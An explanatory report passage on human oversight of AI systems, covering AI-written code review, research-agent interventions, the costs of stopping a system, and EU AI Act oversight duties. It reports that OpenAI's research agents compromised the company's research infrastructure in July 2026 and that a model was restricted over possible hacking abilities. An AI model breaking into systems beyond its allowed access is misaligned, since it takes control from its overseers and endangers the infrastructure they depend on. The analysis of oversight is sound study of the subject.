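The amount of careful work per reviewer stayed about constant, which these shares don't show. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, and the number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number of reviewers grew by half, so each person commented on roughly as many requests as before. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer stayed at about three a month. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment, and the number of requests that no person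 reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The code did not get visibly worse. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost reviews may have caught few problems, or the automated reviewers may have replaced them well. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects, as well as damage that shows up only in later maintenance. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually well prepared for AI.

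Other studies of code review suggest a similar strain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review at all, and that the people involved often steer the AI instead of checking its work independently. It also reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

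OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's own research agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure covers the previous six months and excludes tasks whose outcome was unclear. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded.

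The figure shows that people still contribute, but not that they are better at the work than the agents. A researcher may step in to correct a mistake, supply a fact, or state a preference between two reasonable designs, and OpenAI does not separate these cases.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work, and researchers have other work to do. If long tasks keep needing interventions while this ratio grows, someone has to notice which agents need help, the same problem that operators face when they supervise several robots.

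### Stopping instead of correcting

Stopping a system requires less skill than overriding its answer with a better one, because the overseer does not have to know what the system should have done. A factory visitor who sees smoke can press the emergency button without being able to run the machine. However, the overseer must have the authority to stop the system and a warning they can detect, and the system must have a safe state to fall back to.

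Whether a particular stop is worthwhile depends on costs as well as on accuracy. Let p be the probability that carrying on leads to an accident, L the loss from that accident and c the cost of stopping. If a stop reliably prevents the accident, it is worthwhile whenever

p × L > c

If an accident would lose 1,000 hours of work and a stop would lose one, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of an accident exceeds 0.1%. An overseer whose alarms are right only once in 100 times would lose 100 hours to stops for every 1,000 hours saved. An overseer who replaced the system's answers would have to be right far more often than that.

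OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also reports that on July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with more restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI could do this without being better than the agents at computer security, because it controlled the machines and a halted training run does no further harm. The main weakness was that OpenAI had no warning until after the compromise.

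Restricting one system may move an activity to others instead of ending it. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its new model Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. This shift was harmless if only Astra was dangerous, but if the danger lay in the kind of training, the restriction removed little of it.

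Stopping a system is harmful when the system is keeping something safe. Switching off a ventilator endangers a patient who cannot breathe without it. If a passenger pulls the handbrake while the bold driver from the earlier example is overtaking the van, the car stops in the oncoming lane, which is worse than finishing the manoeuvre or never starting it. The harm can also come more slowly, as when an agency halts the program that calculates benefits and people go unpaid.

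These cases raise c. Suppose that stopping now causes an accident of the same size in 2% of cases. The expected loss from a stop rises from one hour to 21, and the overseer whose alarms are right once in 100 times loses 2,100 hours to save 1,000. The overseer needs much better judgement about when to stop, or somebody has to make stopping safer. Engineers can sometimes do this in advance, for instance by programming a car to pull over instead of braking where it is. Where they cannot, a person who is able to perform the task has to take it over. A nurse who disconnects a faulty ventilator must be able to ventilate the patient by hand.

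Only an expert can recognise some warnings. The overseer in Christiano's network example could watch an attack without recognising it, so a stop button would not help.

### What European law requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. Two articles divide the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

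Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, which includes amendments up to July 2026, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
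- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state"

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use.

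Neither article requires the overseer to outperform the system. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is different from maximising accuracy. An overseer might rightly reject a recommendation that is statistically sound but unlawfully discriminates against the applicant. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected measure task performance, so such a rejection would not count as a benefit in them.

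The law also does not guarantee that overrides will improve decisions. The overseer who overrides all 26 disagreements has enough authority but lowers the number of right answers from 90 to 80. Article 14's requirement to understand the system's capacities and limitations comes closest to requiring overseers to choose well which decisions to override, because an overseer who knows that the system is usually right has a reason to override it less often. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough time, but the amount is not specified.

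For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. Suppose each checker judges 80% of both true and false matches correctly, and they err independently. Both would confirm a false match only 4% of the time, but they would also both confirm a true one only 64% of the time. Because either checker can block a match, the rule protects people from wrongful identification but misses some correct ones. The protection is weaker if the same blurred photograph misleads both checkers.

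These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the four mentioned above, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the original dates as August 2, 2026, and August 2, 2027.

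The Omnibus also softened a general duty, already in force, that covers staff who work with any AI system. Employers previously had to take measures to ensure that these staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26's stricter competence requirement remains, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

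Many existing systems may remain exempt even after the later dates. For a system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, generally requires compliance only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. A private company that installs a hiring program in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it could therefore keep using it without the competent overseer that Article 26 requires.
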